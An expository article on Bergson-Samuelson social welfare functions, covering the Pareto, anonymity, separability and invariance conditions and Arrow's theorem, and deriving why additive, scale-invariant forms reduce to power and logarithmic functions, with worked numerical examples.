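# Bergson-Samuelson social welfare functions: why additivity, anonymity and scale invariance leave only power and logarithmic forms

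## What a social welfare function evaluates

A social welfare function assigns a number to each possible distribution of welfare among people, with higher numbers for socially better distributions. Economists use such functions to compare taxes, public projects and income distributions when a change helps some people and harms others. Philosophers use them to state theories of distributive justice precisely. Bergson–Samuelson functions are named after the economists Abram Bergson, who introduced the idea in 1938, and Paul Samuelson, who developed it in 1947. Neither of them specified the function's shape, but three further requirements nearly determine it. If the function must be a sum with one term for each person, and if neither swapping people's welfare levels nor changing the unit of welfare may affect which distributions are better, then each term must be based on a power or logarithm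 of that person's welfare.

### A choice that efficiency cannot settle

Suppose a government must choose between two policies that affect three people, Anna, Ben and Carla. Under the first, each has a welfare level of 4. Under the second, Anna has 1 while Ben and Carla have 9 each. A welfare profile lists each person's welfare level, always in the same order, so the government is choosing between the profiles (4, 4, 4) and (1, 9, 9).

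In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, Oskar Lange (1942) counts one profile as greater than another when at least one entry is greater and none is less. By this rule (4, 4, 5) is greater than (4, 4, 4). But in the move from (4, 4, 4) to (1, 9, 9), Anna loses 3 while Ben and Carla gain 5 each, so neither profile is greater than the other. If no available policy leads to a greater profile than either of them, both are efficient, which means only that nobody can gain without someone else losing.

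In the 1930s, Nicholas Kaldor tried to get further without judging distributions. He suggested choosing a change whenever the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never do. If Ben and Carla could each give up 2 units of welfare to raise Anna's by 4, (1, 9, 9) would become (5, 7, 7), which is better for everyone than (4, 4, 4). Kaldor's test would therefore pick (1, 9, 9) over (4, 4, 4), and Anna might stay at 1. Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), noted this ethical problem and a formal one found by Tibor Scitovszky: the test can rank each of two states above the other. Arrow added that efficiency doesn't settle the choice even where everyone could gain. Abolishing a tax on one commodity, with suitable transfers, could make everybody better off, but many sets of transfers would do so, and society needs some criterion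 for picking one.

### What Bergson and Samuelson proposed

Abram Bergson, then publishing as Abram Burk, set out the general conditions for maximum welfare in *A Reformulation of Certain Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1938) and compared the versions that earlier economists had given. As Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005) reconstruct the article in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, its central device is a function E that assigns a welfare number to every allocation, meaning every complete account of how much each person consumes and works. Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou had taken a community's welfare to be the sum of its members' satisfactions. Bergson objected that social welfare is not a purely factual matter. Summing satisfactions already involves a value judgement, and he wanted such judgements made explicit.

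Samuelson took this further in his *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), where he held that the function can express any ethical opinion. Someone who cares only about the total can use the sum, which is 12 for (4, 4, 4) and 19 for (1, 9, 9). Someone who cares only about the worst-off person can use the lowest entry, which is 4 for (4, 4, 4) and 1 for (1, 9, 9). They disagree about the policy, and comparing their functions shows exactly which ethical judgement they disagree on.

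Fleurbaey and Mongin defend the Bergson–Samuelson approach on most points, but they call the function useless for policy decisions in the form its founders left it, because the founders never specified its mathematical shape. The conditions that follow begin to specify it.

### Ranking, Pareto, continuity and anonymity

A ranking of profiles has to be complete, meaning that for any two profiles, either one is better or they are equally good. It also has to be consistent, meaning that if one profile is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Majority rule is not consistent, because it can rank profiles in a cycle. Two people out of three do better under (2, 3, 1) than under (1, 2, 3), two do better under (3, 1, 2) than under (2, 3, 1), and two do better under (1, 2, 3) than under (3, 1, 2).

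The Pareto condition turns Lange's comparison into a requirement on the ranking. If nobody is worse off and somebody is better off, the profile is better, so (4, 4, 5) must rank above (4, 4, 4). If everyone's welfare is the same in two states, the states are equally good. Fleurbaey and Mongin show that this second requirement is exactly what allows us to write Bergson's E as a function of people's welfare alone, E = W(u1, ..., un). Two different allocations of bread and wine that both lead to (4, 4, 4) then count as equally good. Anyone who thinks that rights or desert matter apart from their effects on welfare has reason to object to this requirement.

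Continuity means that the ranking has no sudden jumps. More exactly, if (4, 4, 4) is at least as good as every profile in a sequence, and the sequence approaches some limit, then (4, 4, 4) is at least as good as the limit too. A rule that compares profiles by their worst-off person, and by the next worst-off only to break a tie, is not continuous. It ranks (4, 4, 4) above (3.9, 9, 9), (3.99, 9, 9), and so on, however close Anna comes to 4, but it ranks (4, 9, 9) above (4, 4, 4). No numerical function can represent that rule's whole ranking, whereas a continuous ranking can always be represented by one.

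Anonymity means that swapping two people's welfare levels leaves the evaluation unchanged, so (1, 9, 9), (9, 1, 9) and (9, 9, 1) are equally good. Together with the Pareto condition, it settles some choices that Pareto alone leaves open. For example, Anna is better off in (5, 1, 6) and Ben is better off in (2, 5, 6), so Pareto alone doesn't rank them. But (5, 1, 6) is as good as (1, 5, 6) by anonymity, and (2, 5, 6) is better than (1, 5, 6) by Pareto. The two conditions still don't settle the running example. However we rearrange (1, 9, 9), somebody has less than 4 and somebody has more, so the choice needs a judgement about how much Anna's loss counts against Ben's and Carla's gains.

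### Why only the ranking counts

Suppose we judge profiles by the product of their entries. The product is 64 for (4, 4, 4) and 81 for (1, 9, 9), so (1, 9, 9) is better. Taking logarithms of these products gives 4.16 and 4.39, and taking cube roots gives 4 and 4.33, so the order stays the same. Any relabelling of the products that keeps higher numbers higher gives the same social decisions, which is why Samuelson wrote that the function "need only be ordinally defined". So a product 27 per cent higher does not make (1, 9, 9) 27 per cent better than (4, 4, 4).

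A social welfare function is additive if we can write it as a sum of one term per person, possibly after relabelling its values. The product of individual welfare levels is additive in this sense because its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

Unlike this harmless step, relabelling each person's welfare before adding up can change the ranking. Replacing every welfare level u by −1/u also keeps higher levels higher, but the sums become −0.75 for (4, 4, 4) and −1.22 for (1, 9, 9). The first distribution now ranks higher, whereas the plain sums of 12 and 19 favour the second. Samuelson allowed changes in the individual numbers only if the function W changes its form to compensate. Here, if v = −1/u, the compensating function is the sum of −1/v, which gives back 12 and 19.

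### What the welfare numbers must carry

So a fixed form such as "the sum" or "the product" is meaningful only if the individual numbers have meaning of their own. The table shows how three changes in the numbers affect the example, using the plain sum and the sum of −1/u because the two disagree before any change.

| Change in the numbers | The two profiles | Better by the sum of u | Better by the sum of −1/u |
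|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 4, 4) and (1, 9, 9) | (1, 9, 9) | (4, 4, 4) |
| Multiply everyone's by 10 | (40, 40, 40) and (10, 90, 90) | (10, 90, 90) | (40, 40, 40) |
| Add 10 to everyone's | (14, 14, 14) and (11, 19, 19) | (11, 19, 19) | (11, 19, 19) |
| Multiply only Anna's by 10 | (40, 4, 4) and (10, 9, 9) | (40, 4, 4) | (10, 9, 9) |

Multiplying only Anna's numbers reverses both rankings. The numbers must therefore be comparable between people, so that a 4 for Anna means the same level of welfare as a 4 for Ben. Anonymity also requires this, because swapping two people's numbers makes sense only if both are measured on the same scale.

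Adding 10 to everyone's utility u doesn't change how the sum of utilities ranks two distributions, but it can reverse how the sum of −1/u ranks them. The second ranking depends on where zero is set, so moving the zero changes the moral view the function expresses. Multiplying everyone's utility by 10 changes neither ranking, so neither depends on the unit of measurement.

A ratio scale has a meaningful zero and an arbitrary unit. Length is measured on a ratio scale, so something twice as long as another in metres is also twice as long in feet. Celsius is not a ratio scale because its zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. If welfare is measured on a ratio scale common to everyone, we can say that Ben, at 9, has nine times Anna's welfare. Whether any actual measure of welfare supports such comparisons is a hard empirical and philosophical question.

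### Arrow's theorem and Samuelson's reply

Arrow used the name "social welfare function" for a rule that takes only each person's ranking of social states, with no welfare numbers, and produces a social ranking. He required that the rule work for a wide range of individual rankings, that it respond positively or at least not negatively when a state rises in people's rankings, that society's choice between two states depend only on how people rank those two, that no social preference be fixed in advance, and that nobody be a dictator. He proved that with three or more alternatives no rule meets all of these conditions. The difficulty is that the rule cannot take account of how much each person gains or loses. Suppose one policy gives (4, 4, 4) and the other gives (1, 9, 9), (3.9, 9, 9) or (0.1, 4.1, 4.1). In each case Anna prefers the first policy and Ben and Carla prefer the second, so Arrow's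 rule must return the same answer. Arrow acknowledged that his conditions rule out comparisons of welfare between people. He nevertheless held that the theorem applied to Bergson's function, because Bergson too described people by their rankings and wanted a social ranking for every set of them. He also defended the requirement that only rankings of the two states at issue count. If all the wine in the world is destroyed, he argued, wine-lovers should not get extra bread because they used to like wine.

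Samuelson (1981), in *Bergsonian welfare economics*, dismissed as "quite confused rumors" the idea that Arrow had shown the function to be non-existent or self-contradictory. He argued, among other things, that Bergson needs a social ranking for only one set of individual rankings, the actual one. Fleurbaey and Mongin find this beside the point, because the method is supposed to work for any society, and in 1976 other theorists had produced versions of the theorem for a single set of rankings. Samuelson had a better argument against neutrality, a condition used in those versions, which requires the same pattern of individual preferences always to lead to the same social preference. If one person has 100 chocolates and another has none, and it is better to move one chocolate across, neutrality implies that it is better to move all 100. Samuelson also sketched a function that uses only people's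 tastes and has no dictator. The version that Fleurbaey and Mongin work out finds the fraction of a fixed bundle of goods that each person would consider just as good as what they have, then ranks allocations by the lowest fraction. This violates Arrow's condition that the social ranking of two states depends only on how individuals rank those two states, so the real dispute is over whether that condition is reasonable. Arrow accepted in 1983 that such functions exist. A function of comparable welfare levels, like those in the table, avoids Arrow's result more simply because it can distinguish (3.9, 9, 9) from (0.1, 4.1, 4.1), which Arrow's rule cannot, but someone has to supply the comparisons.

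### The order of work

Writing or judging a social welfare function takes five steps. First, we ask whether the evaluation should be additive and whether it should be unaffected by multiplying everyone's welfare by a common factor. The answer on additivity depends on whether people whose welfare is the same in both options should influence the choice. Second, if both answers are yes, we derive the possible forms, as Burk did for consumers in 1936. Third, we check whether the welfare numbers have the comparability and the zero that those forms need. Fourth, we choose the exponent, which decides between (4, 4, 4) and (1, 9, 9). Fifth, we apply it to inequality and to benefits at different dates. The third step must come before the fourth because an exponent chosen for one zero point can give the opposite answer with another, as adding 10 to everyone's welfare did in the table.

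## Deciding whether the evaluation should be additive and scale-invariant

Suppose two policies give Carla the same welfare and differ only in what they do for Anna and Ben. Separability requires that the ranking of the two policies not depend on Carla's level. If welfare levels of (4, 4, 1) for Anna, Ben and Carla are better than (3, 6, 1), then (4, 4, 10) must be better than (3, 6, 10), and the same holds for any other level Carla might have.

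Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, state that for societies of three or more people, a ranking of welfare profiles satisfies continuity, anonymity, strong Pareto and separability exactly when it ranks profiles by the sum g(u1) + ... + g(un) for some continuous, increasing function g. Everyone has the same g, but these conditions don't otherwise restrict its shape. If welfare is positive, g could be u, √u, log u, −1/u or a more complicated function.

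### From separability to a sum

If we rank profiles by a sum of g(u), Carla's term is the same in both sums and cancels out, so the ranking is separable. For the other direction, Blackorby and colleagues combine two older theorems. Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that a continuous ranking can be represented by a continuous function f(u1, ..., un). The Pareto condition makes f increase with each person's welfare, and anonymity makes it symmetric. Separability lets us evaluate any group by itself, whatever the others have. These groups can overlap. For example, Anna and Ben form one group, and Ben and Carla form another. W. M. Gorman proved in 1968 that f must then be a sum of one term per person, or an increasing function of such a sum. Because f is symmetric, we can use the same term for everyone.

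Constructing g step by step shows why the overlap matters. Everyone starts at 1, and one person's move from 1 to 2 counts as one step. If (x, 1, 1) is exactly as good as (2, 2, 1), then a move from 1 to x is worth two steps. If (y, 1, 1) is exactly as good as (x, 2, 1), then a move from 1 to y is worth three.

If the steps add up, (2, 2, 2) must also be worth three steps, and separability guarantees that it is. We know that (x, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 1) are equally good. Carla has 1 in both, so by separability they stay equally good when we raise her to 2, which means (x, 1, 2) is as good as (2, 2, 2). By anonymity, (x, 1, 2) is as good as (x, 2, 1), which is as good as (y, 1, 1). The argument needs Carla because we change her level while the comparison between Anna and Ben stays fixed.

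If we rank profiles by the product of their entries, the levels x and y are 4 and 8. The levels 1, 2, 4 and 8 are equal steps apart in g, so g is the logarithm. If we rank profiles by the sum of their entries, x and y are 3 and 4, so g is a straight line. A level m is half a step above 1 if (m, m, 1) is as good as (2, 1, 1). By continuity, we can keep halving the steps, which fixes g at every level in between.

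### Why two people are not enough

With only two people, separability adds nothing to the Pareto condition, which already ranks options by one person's welfare when the other is unaffected. A two-person ranking can therefore meet every condition without being representable as a sum.

The ranking given by W = u1 + u2 + √(u1·u2) is anonymous, Paretian and scale-invariant, because swapping the two people leaves W unchanged, a gain to either of them raises it, and doubling both levels doubles it. A small gain to the person at u1 raises W at the rate 1 + ½√(u2/u1). If one person is at 1 and the other at 4, the rates are 2 and 1.25, so a small gain counts 1.6 times as much for the worse-off person. The ratio between levels 4 and 16 is also 1.6. If a sum g(u1) + g(u2) gave the same ranking, these ratios would multiply, and a gain at level 1 would count 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 times as much as a gain at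 level 16. Under W it counts 2.67 times as much, so no g reproduces this ranking.

If we extend W to three people by adding their welfare levels and the square root of each pair's product, the resulting function violates separability. With Carla at 1, (4, 4, 1) scores 17 and (1, 8.5, 1) scores 17.3. With Carla at 36, (4, 4, 36) scores 72 and (1, 8.5, 36) scores 71.9. Changing Carla's level reverses the ranking of the two outcomes for Anna and Ben.

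We can also derive a sum for two people from a rule that covers populations of every size, as Blackorby and colleagues do. They take a group within a population of three or more and replace each member's welfare with the level that would be just as good for the group if every member had it. If this replacement never makes a difference, then continuity, anonymity and the Pareto condition give the same g for every population size, including two. So the power forms apply to a choice between two people only if we want the rule for two to fit with a rule for larger groups.

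### Reasons to ignore unaffected people

Separability makes evaluation much easier. If a new bus route affects only two districts, we need to know about welfare only in those districts. Without separability, the choice of route could depend on the welfare of unaffected people in another country. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, add that we need not settle exactly who belongs to society, as long as we include everyone with a stake in the choice.

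Blackorby and colleagues also argue for separability from a weaker claim, that the welfare of the dead should not affect our choice between two options if their birth dates, lengths of life and lifetime welfare are the same under both. For example, it seems hard to believe that the welfare of medieval peasants should affect our choice between two pension systems. If we accept this claim and apply the Pareto condition to lifetime welfare, we have to accept separability for the living too.

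The proof uses the Pareto condition, which implies that two histories are equally good if everyone has the same lifetime welfare in both, even if people's birth dates and lengths of life differ. Suppose Carla is alive and unaffected by a choice between two policies. We can replace each option with an equally good one in which Carla lived and died before Anna and Ben were born. Her welfare is irrelevant to the choice between the new options because she is dead. Since the new options are exactly as good as the original ones, her welfare is also irrelevant to the original choice.

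Opponents can reject the assumption that dates make no difference. If inequality between contemporaries is worse than inequality between a Roman and someone alive today, then moving Carla out of Anna's lifetime removes something bad, so the new options are not equivalent to the old ones. These opponents can agree that the dead are irrelevant and still deny that unaffected contemporaries are irrelevant.

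### Inequality as a relation between people

An additive function favours equality if g is concave, meaning that each extra unit of welfare adds less than the one before. Moving some welfare from a better-off to a worse-off person then raises the sum. But the extra value comes from how badly off the recipient is, not from how they compare with others. Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality and Poverty?*, counts this as an obvious defect of separability, because it allows compassion for absolute poverty but not for relative inequality.

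Functions related to the Gini index, a common measure of income inequality, depend on comparisons between people. For three people, one such function adds 5 times the lowest welfare level, 3 times the middle one and 1 times the highest. This equals three times total welfare minus the sum of the gaps between every pair of people, so a person unaffected by a change still enters the evaluation through the gaps between their welfare and that of the others.

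| Profile | Total welfare | Sum of the gaps | 3 × total − gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 1) | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| (3, 6, 1) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| (4, 4, 10) | 18 | 12 | 42 |
| (3, 6, 10) | 19 | 14 | 43 |

In each pair of rows, Anna loses 1 and Ben gains 2. If Carla has 1, the change adds 4 to the gaps, and the more equal profile ranks higher. If Carla has 10, Ben's gain brings him closer to her, so the change adds only 2 to the gaps and the ranking reverses. This violates separability, but we should expect that from anyone who dislikes the gaps themselves.

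Defenders of separability can reply that, on the opposing view, Carla's gap with Ben counts even if she lives on another continent or died centuries ago. Their opponents could count only gaps within one society or generation, but then they must explain where its borders lie and why. Which side to take depends on what seems wrong with (3, 6, 10). An additive function with a concave g can express the complaint that Anna has only 3, but no additive function can express the complaint that she has less than Ben and Carla.

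### Rank-weighted functions

Rank-separability, a condition that the economist Udo Ebert studied in 1988, is a compromise between ignoring Carla and letting her matter without limit. It applies separability only to people who keep their place in the order from worst off to best off. In the table, Carla is the worst off in both (4, 4, 1) and (3, 6, 1). Raising her from 1 to 2 adds 5 to both scores, so the ranking of the two distributions stays the same, as rank-separability requires. Raising her to 10 changes her place in the order, so the condition no longer applies.

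With continuity and the Pareto condition, rank-separability leads to a sum in which each rank can have its own g. Suppose we also require scale invariance and the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving welfare from a better-off to a worse-off person never makes things worse if the recipient ends up no better off than the giver. For positive welfare, d'Aspremont and Gevers show that Ebert's results then lead to a sum of rank-weighted powers, in which we raise each person's welfare to a common exponent and multiply it by a weight that never grows as we move up the ranks. The exponent can be negative if we put a minus sign in front. A product of welfare levels with a separate exponent for each rank also qualifies.

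Scale invariance leads to the power and logarithmic forms, and full separability rules out giving different ranks different weights. Such weights can change which distribution is judged better. Summing square roots gives 6 for (4, 4, 4) and 7 for (1, 9, 9), but weighting the square roots by 5, 3 and 1, from the lowest value to the highest, gives 18 and 17. Anyone who uses rank weights has to justify them as well as the exponent.

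If we drop rank-separability too, many more functions are possible. Sakamoto gives an example from Kevin Roberts, which is total welfare minus the square root of the summed squared distances from the mean. This function is scale-invariant, and every comparison depends on everybody's welfare.

### Two things that multiplication can mean

Scale invariance requires that multiplying everyone's welfare in both options by the same positive number never changes which option is better. If Anna's number rises from 4 to 40, we may have switched to a unit a tenth of the size, leaving her life unchanged, or we may have kept the unit, and her life has become far better.

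Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, credit Amartya Sen with drawing attention to this ambiguity in 1977. Sen found invariance reasonable for a change of unit but "quite a restriction" for a general rise in welfare. The usual argument for scale invariance is that welfare has no natural unit, so an arbitrary choice of unit should not affect social decisions. This argument supports invariance only when Anna's life is unchanged.

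Morreau and Weymark show the gap with a rule that contains a threshold. Suppose that we measure welfare by life expectancy in years, as they suggest, and regard 25 years as the minimum acceptable. If both people reach 25 under both options, we choose the option with the higher total. Otherwise we choose the one with the higher minimum. Both people reach 25 under (40, 70) and (50, 50), so we choose (40, 70), which has a total of 110 rather than 100. If every life becomes half as long, the options are (20, 35) and (25, 25). One person now falls below 25 under the first option, so we choose (25, 25). The choice has reversed, so the rule is not scale-invariant.

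If we count these shorter lives in half-years, the options become (40, 70) and (50, 50) again, and the threshold becomes 50 half-years. The rule still selects the equal option, because changing the unit does not change the lives. The same lists of numbers lead to opposite choices in years and in half-years only because they describe different lives.

The traditional theory rules this out by ranking lists of numbers the same way whatever the unit. Morreau and Weymark instead allow a separate ranking for each unit and require only that these rankings order the same lives in the same way. We can then choose any ranking for one unit and convert it for the others. So the fact that the unit is arbitrary does not restrict the shape of g.

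### Dollars and yen

Sakamoto makes the same point with money, using an exchange rate of 100 yen to the dollar. For any g, if we rank dollar incomes by the sum of g(u), we can rank yen incomes by the sum of g(0.01u) and always reach the same decision.

For example, let g count every dollar up to $30,000 as 20 points and every dollar above that as 1 point. Sakamoto compares the incomes ($10,000, $50,000, $150,000) with ($20,000, $30,000, $50,000). With this g, the first distribution scores 1.54 million and the second 1.62 million, so the second, which has less severe poverty, is better. If all six incomes are ten times higher, nobody is poor. The first then scores 3.81 million and the second 2.71 million, so the first, which has the larger total income, is better. Sakamoto finds both judgements natural, but they cannot both be true under scale invariance.

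This g works in yen as long as we convert the line from $30,000 to ¥3 million. If we kept the number 30,000 after changing currency, almost everyone would appear rich.

The philosopher Jacob Nebel concludes in *Utils and Shmutils* that a social welfare function should take quantities of welfare, such as 1 util, as its inputs rather than bare numbers. A constant such as $30,000 is also a quantity, so its number changes when the unit does. In *Extensive measurement in social choice*, Nebel also notes that it is not obvious why invariance to a change of unit should require invariance to a real change in the quantities. In another paper, Nebel replaces the numbers with the levels of well-being they stand for, which lets us say directly which comparisons of welfare make sense, without any invariance condition.

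### Scale invariance as an ethical claim

Scale invariance has to be defended as a claim about real welfare. In an additive function, it means that the priority of a worse-off person over a better-off one depends only on the ratio of their welfare levels. If a small gain to Anna at welfare level 1 counts three times as much as the same gain to Ben at level 9, it must also count three times as much when Anna is at 100 and Ben is at 900.

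One defence of scale invariance is that a function can violate it only by giving a special role to some particular amount of welfare, like the 25 years or the $30,000 above. Anyone who includes such an amount has to say what a life at that level is like and why our priorities should change around it. If no level except zero has such a role, doubling everyone's welfare cannot change how the function ranks distributions, so it is scale-invariant. There is also a practical reason to accept the condition. A method of measuring welfare may show that Ben has nine times as much as Anna without showing whether Anna is above a threshold, and then we cannot apply a rule that depends on the threshold.

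Sakamoto's poverty example is the natural objection to scale invariance, but it concerns income. A poverty line matters partly because people below it go hungry, and hunger already lowers their welfare. If the numbers measure welfare properly, they already include much of the reason for a special line. The objection is stronger for someone who believes in a minimally acceptable level of welfare, as in Morreau and Weymark's example. Someone who can also say where that level lies should reject scale invariance.

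### Adding the same amount to everyone

Translation invariance requires that adding the same number to everyone's welfare in both options never changes which option is better. In an additive function, this makes priority depend on the difference between two people's levels. Anna has the same priority over Ben when they are at 1 and 9 as when they are at 101 and 109, although in the second case Ben has only 8 per cent more than she does.

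The additive functions that meet this condition are the plain sum and the exponentials. The inequality-averse exponentials are called Kolm–Pollak functions, after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak. They are minus the sum of e^(−cu), with c above 0. Adding 10 to everyone's welfare multiplies every term by e^(−10c), so the ranking of any two distributions stays the same. The sum of e^(cu) also meets the condition, but it favours inequality.

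Multiplying every value by the same number can reverse these rankings. With c = 0.1, (4, 4, 4) scores −2.01 and (1, 9, 9) scores −1.72, so the unequal profile is better. After we multiply by 10, (40, 40, 40) scores −0.055 and (10, 90, 90) scores −0.368, so the equal profile is better. As with the poverty line, we have to convert c whenever we change the unit, so Kolm–Pollak rankings are not scale-invariant even though the unit is arbitrary.

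Some authors require a stronger invariance, in which the change can differ from person to person. If a ranking has to stay the same when we add a different constant to each person's welfare, Blackorby and colleagues show that anonymity and a weak Pareto condition leave only the plain sum. If it has to stay the same when we multiply each person's welfare by a different factor, d'Aspremont and Gevers show that anonymity, continuity and the Pareto condition leave only the product. Neither result has to assume separability. But these invariance conditions suit cases where we cannot compare Anna's welfare level with Ben's, and it is then hard to see why swapping their numbers should make no difference.

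### Requiring both

Sometimes authors require that a ranking stay the same when we add the same constant to every amount or multiply every amount by the same factor. This is a strong requirement. In Sakamoto's example, we would have to rank ($1, $5, $10) against ($2, $3, $5) the same way as ($11 million, $15 million, $20 million) against ($12 million, $13 million, $15 million).

Given separability, continuity, anonymity and the Pareto condition, only the plain sum satisfies both scale and translation invariance, a result that Blackorby and colleagues attribute to Eric Maskin (1978). Let r be the weight of a small gain to someone at welfare level 1 divided by its weight to someone at level 2. By scale invariance, r is also the ratio between levels 2 and 4. By translation invariance, it is then the ratio between levels 1 and 3, which are the same distance apart as 2 and 4. But in a sum, the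 ratio between 1 and 3 is the ratio between 1 and 2 times the ratio between 2 and 3. Both of those ratios are r, since each pair of levels differs by 1. So r = r × r, which means that r is 1. The same steps work for any other levels, so a unit of welfare counts equally at every level.

Blackorby and colleagues see an advantage for the plain sum here, because other choices of g need more information about welfare. A power function does need a meaningful zero, but that doesn't make the plain sum the right ethical view. Morreau and Weymark's argument applies to a shift of zero as well as to a change of unit, because we can adjust the function to match the new numbers.

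Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers showed in 1978 that without continuity, three kinds of ranking pass. The first ranks by the sum whenever two sums differ, but may break ties in other ways. The second is leximin, the discontinuous rule from the first section, which compares the worst-off first and moves up only to break ties. The third compares the best-off first and moves down only to break ties. It is ruled out if, in even one case, raising a worse-off person and lowering a better-off one, without reversing their order, makes things no worse. Leximin passes both tests because it uses only the order of welfare levels, which neither change affects. But it also ranks (4, 4, 4) above (3.99, 1000, 1000). Sakamoto calls the result a kind of impossibility theorem, since the sum ignores distribution and leximin almost entirely ignores the total.

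Weakening separability allows rank-weighted sums, which pass both tests and still favour equality. With the weights 5, 3 and 1, adding 10 to everyone's welfare adds 90 to every score, and multiplying everyone's welfare by 10 multiplies every score by 10, so neither change affects the ranking of distributions. The table lists the functions that remain for positive welfare, given continuity, anonymity and the Pareto condition. The entries in the last column also require the Pigou–Dalton principle.

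| Change that must not affect the ranking | With full separability | With rank-separability only |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying everyone's welfare by the same number | Powers, logarithms and negative powers | The same forms with rank weights, where they are not inequality-loving |
| Adding the same number to everyone's welfare | Exponentials and the plain sum | Inequality-averse exponentials and the plain sum, with rank weights |
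| Both | The plain sum | The plain sum with rank weights |

If we accept full separability and continuity and want to give priority to the worse off, we have to give up either scale invariance or invariance to adding the same constant to everyone's welfare. Giving up the second means that welfare must be measured on a ratio scale.

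## Deriving the power, logarithmic and negative-power forms

Separability, continuity, anonymity and the Pareto condition together let us rank welfare profiles by a sum g(u1) + ... + g(un), where g is continuous and increasing. If welfare levels are positive, adding scale invariance leaves only three forms of g: u^p for positive p, log u, and −u^(−q) for positive q. Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism* lists these forms but omits the proof, which takes five steps and uses only algebra and continuity.

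### From scale invariance to a straight line

For any two welfare levels u and v, some level m between them makes g(m) the average of g(u) and g(v), because g is continuous and increasing. If Anna and Ben move from (u, v) to (m, m) and Carla's welfare stays the same, the sum of the g values doesn't change, so the two profiles are equally good.

If everyone's welfare is multiplied by a factor λ, the two profiles are still equally good by scale invariance, so g(λm) must be the average of g(λu) and g(λv). Rescaling therefore preserves midpoints as measured by g.

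Plot g(λu) against g(u) for every positive u, with λ fixed. Choose any two points on this graph and draw the straight line through them. The point of the graph halfway between them lies on the line. So do the points a quarter and three quarters of the way along, and so on with each further halving. These points come as close together as we like, and the graph has no jumps, so the whole graph is a straight line. Its intercept A and slope B can depend on λ but not on u:

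g(λu) = A(λ) + B(λ) × g(u)

The slope is positive because g(λu) and g(u) both rise with u. For example, if g(u) = √u, then g(4u) = 2√u, so A(4) = 0 and B(4) = 2.

Textbooks often derive this line differently. Scale invariance makes the sum of g(λu) an increasing function of the sum of g(u). This is a case of Pexider's equation, whose continuous solutions are straight lines.

### Removing the unknown functions

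The equation has three unknown functions, A, B and g, and the next two steps leave only g and one constant. Subtracting a constant from g lowers every total by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the ranking. We can therefore subtract whatever makes g(1) equal to 0. Putting u = 1 in the equation then gives A(λ) = g(λ), and so

g(λu) = g(λ) + B(λ) × g(u)

Here λ is a scale factor and u is a welfare level, but both are just positive numbers, and λu is the same as uλ. If we swap them, the left side stays the same, so the two right sides must be equal:

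g(λ) + B(λ) × g(u) = g(u) + B(u) × g(λ)

Collecting terms gives g(u) × (B(λ) − 1) = g(λ) × (B(u) − 1). Now set λ = 2. Since g increases and g(1) is 0, g(2) is positive and we can divide by it. Writing k for the constant (B(2) − 1)/g(2), we get

B(u) = 1 + k × g(u)

for every positive u. The swap is the point at which the proof needs positive welfare. Every positive level is also a possible scale factor, but zero and negative levels are not, and no positive factor turns a level of 1 into either of them.

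### If k is zero, g is a logarithm

When k = 0, B is always 1, and the equation becomes g(λu) = g(λ) + g(u), so g turns products into sums. Let c = g(2). Then g(4) = 2c and g(8) = 3c. Since √2 × √2 = 2, g(√2) = c/2, and since 2 × ½ = 1, g(½) = −c. In the same way, g(2^t) = tc for every fraction t, positive or negative. These numbers 2^t come as close as we like to any positive number, so by continuity g(u) = c log₂ u. Changing the base of the logarithm only multiplies it by a positive constant, and c is positive because g increases. Neither constant changes the ranking, so we can rank profiles by the sum of log u.

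### If k is not zero, g is a power

When k is not 0, the function that turns products into products is B. Substituting the equation for g into the equation for B gives

B(λu) = 1 + k × g(λ) + k × B(λ) × g(u) = B(λ) × (1 + k × g(u)) = B(λ) × B(u)

Because B is positive, we can take its logarithm, and log B turns products into sums. The argument with powers of 2 then applies to log B, so log B(u) = p × log u for some number p, which means that B(u) = u^p. Putting this into B(u) = 1 + k × g(u) and solving for g gives

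g(u) = (u^p − 1)/k

The exponent p cannot be 0 here, since g would then be 0 at every level. For g to increase, k must have the same sign as p, because u^p rises with u when p is positive and falls when p is negative. Dropping the constants again, we rank profiles by the sum of u^p if p is above 0 and by minus the sum of u^p if p is below 0.

The mathematics book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) solves the same equation on the way to its results about entropy. It assumes only that g is measurable, a very mild regularity condition, and not that g is increasing or continuous. This allows one more solution, a constant g. The Pareto condition excludes this solution because a constant g would make every profile equally good.

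If g is smooth, differentiation also shows why the logarithm belongs in a family of powers. In both cases above, B(λ) = λ^p, with p = 0 for the logarithm. Differentiating g(λu) = g(λ) + B(λ) × g(u) with respect to u and setting u = 1 shows that a small gain at level λ counts λ^(p−1) times as much as the same gain at level 1. Integrating these weights from 1 to u gives g, up to a constant factor. The integral is (u^p − 1)/p when p ≠ 0 and log u when p = 0. Economists usually write the weight as u^(−η), where η = 1 − p is the inequality aversion. If a person's welfare is 1 per cent higher, an extra unit for them counts about η per cent less.

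### The minus sign and the single formula

A sum of negative powers needs a minus sign in front, because without it the ranking of profiles is reversed and maximising the sum selects the worst option. For example, the sum of 1/u is 0.75 for (4, 4, 4) and 0.6 for (5, 5, 5), although everyone is better off at 5. With the minus sign, the values are −0.75 and −0.6, so the better profile has the higher number.

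A single formula covers all the cases. We are free to choose the size of k in (u^p − 1)/k, and choosing k = p gives (u^p − 1)/p, or in terms of inequality aversion

g(u) = (u^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η)

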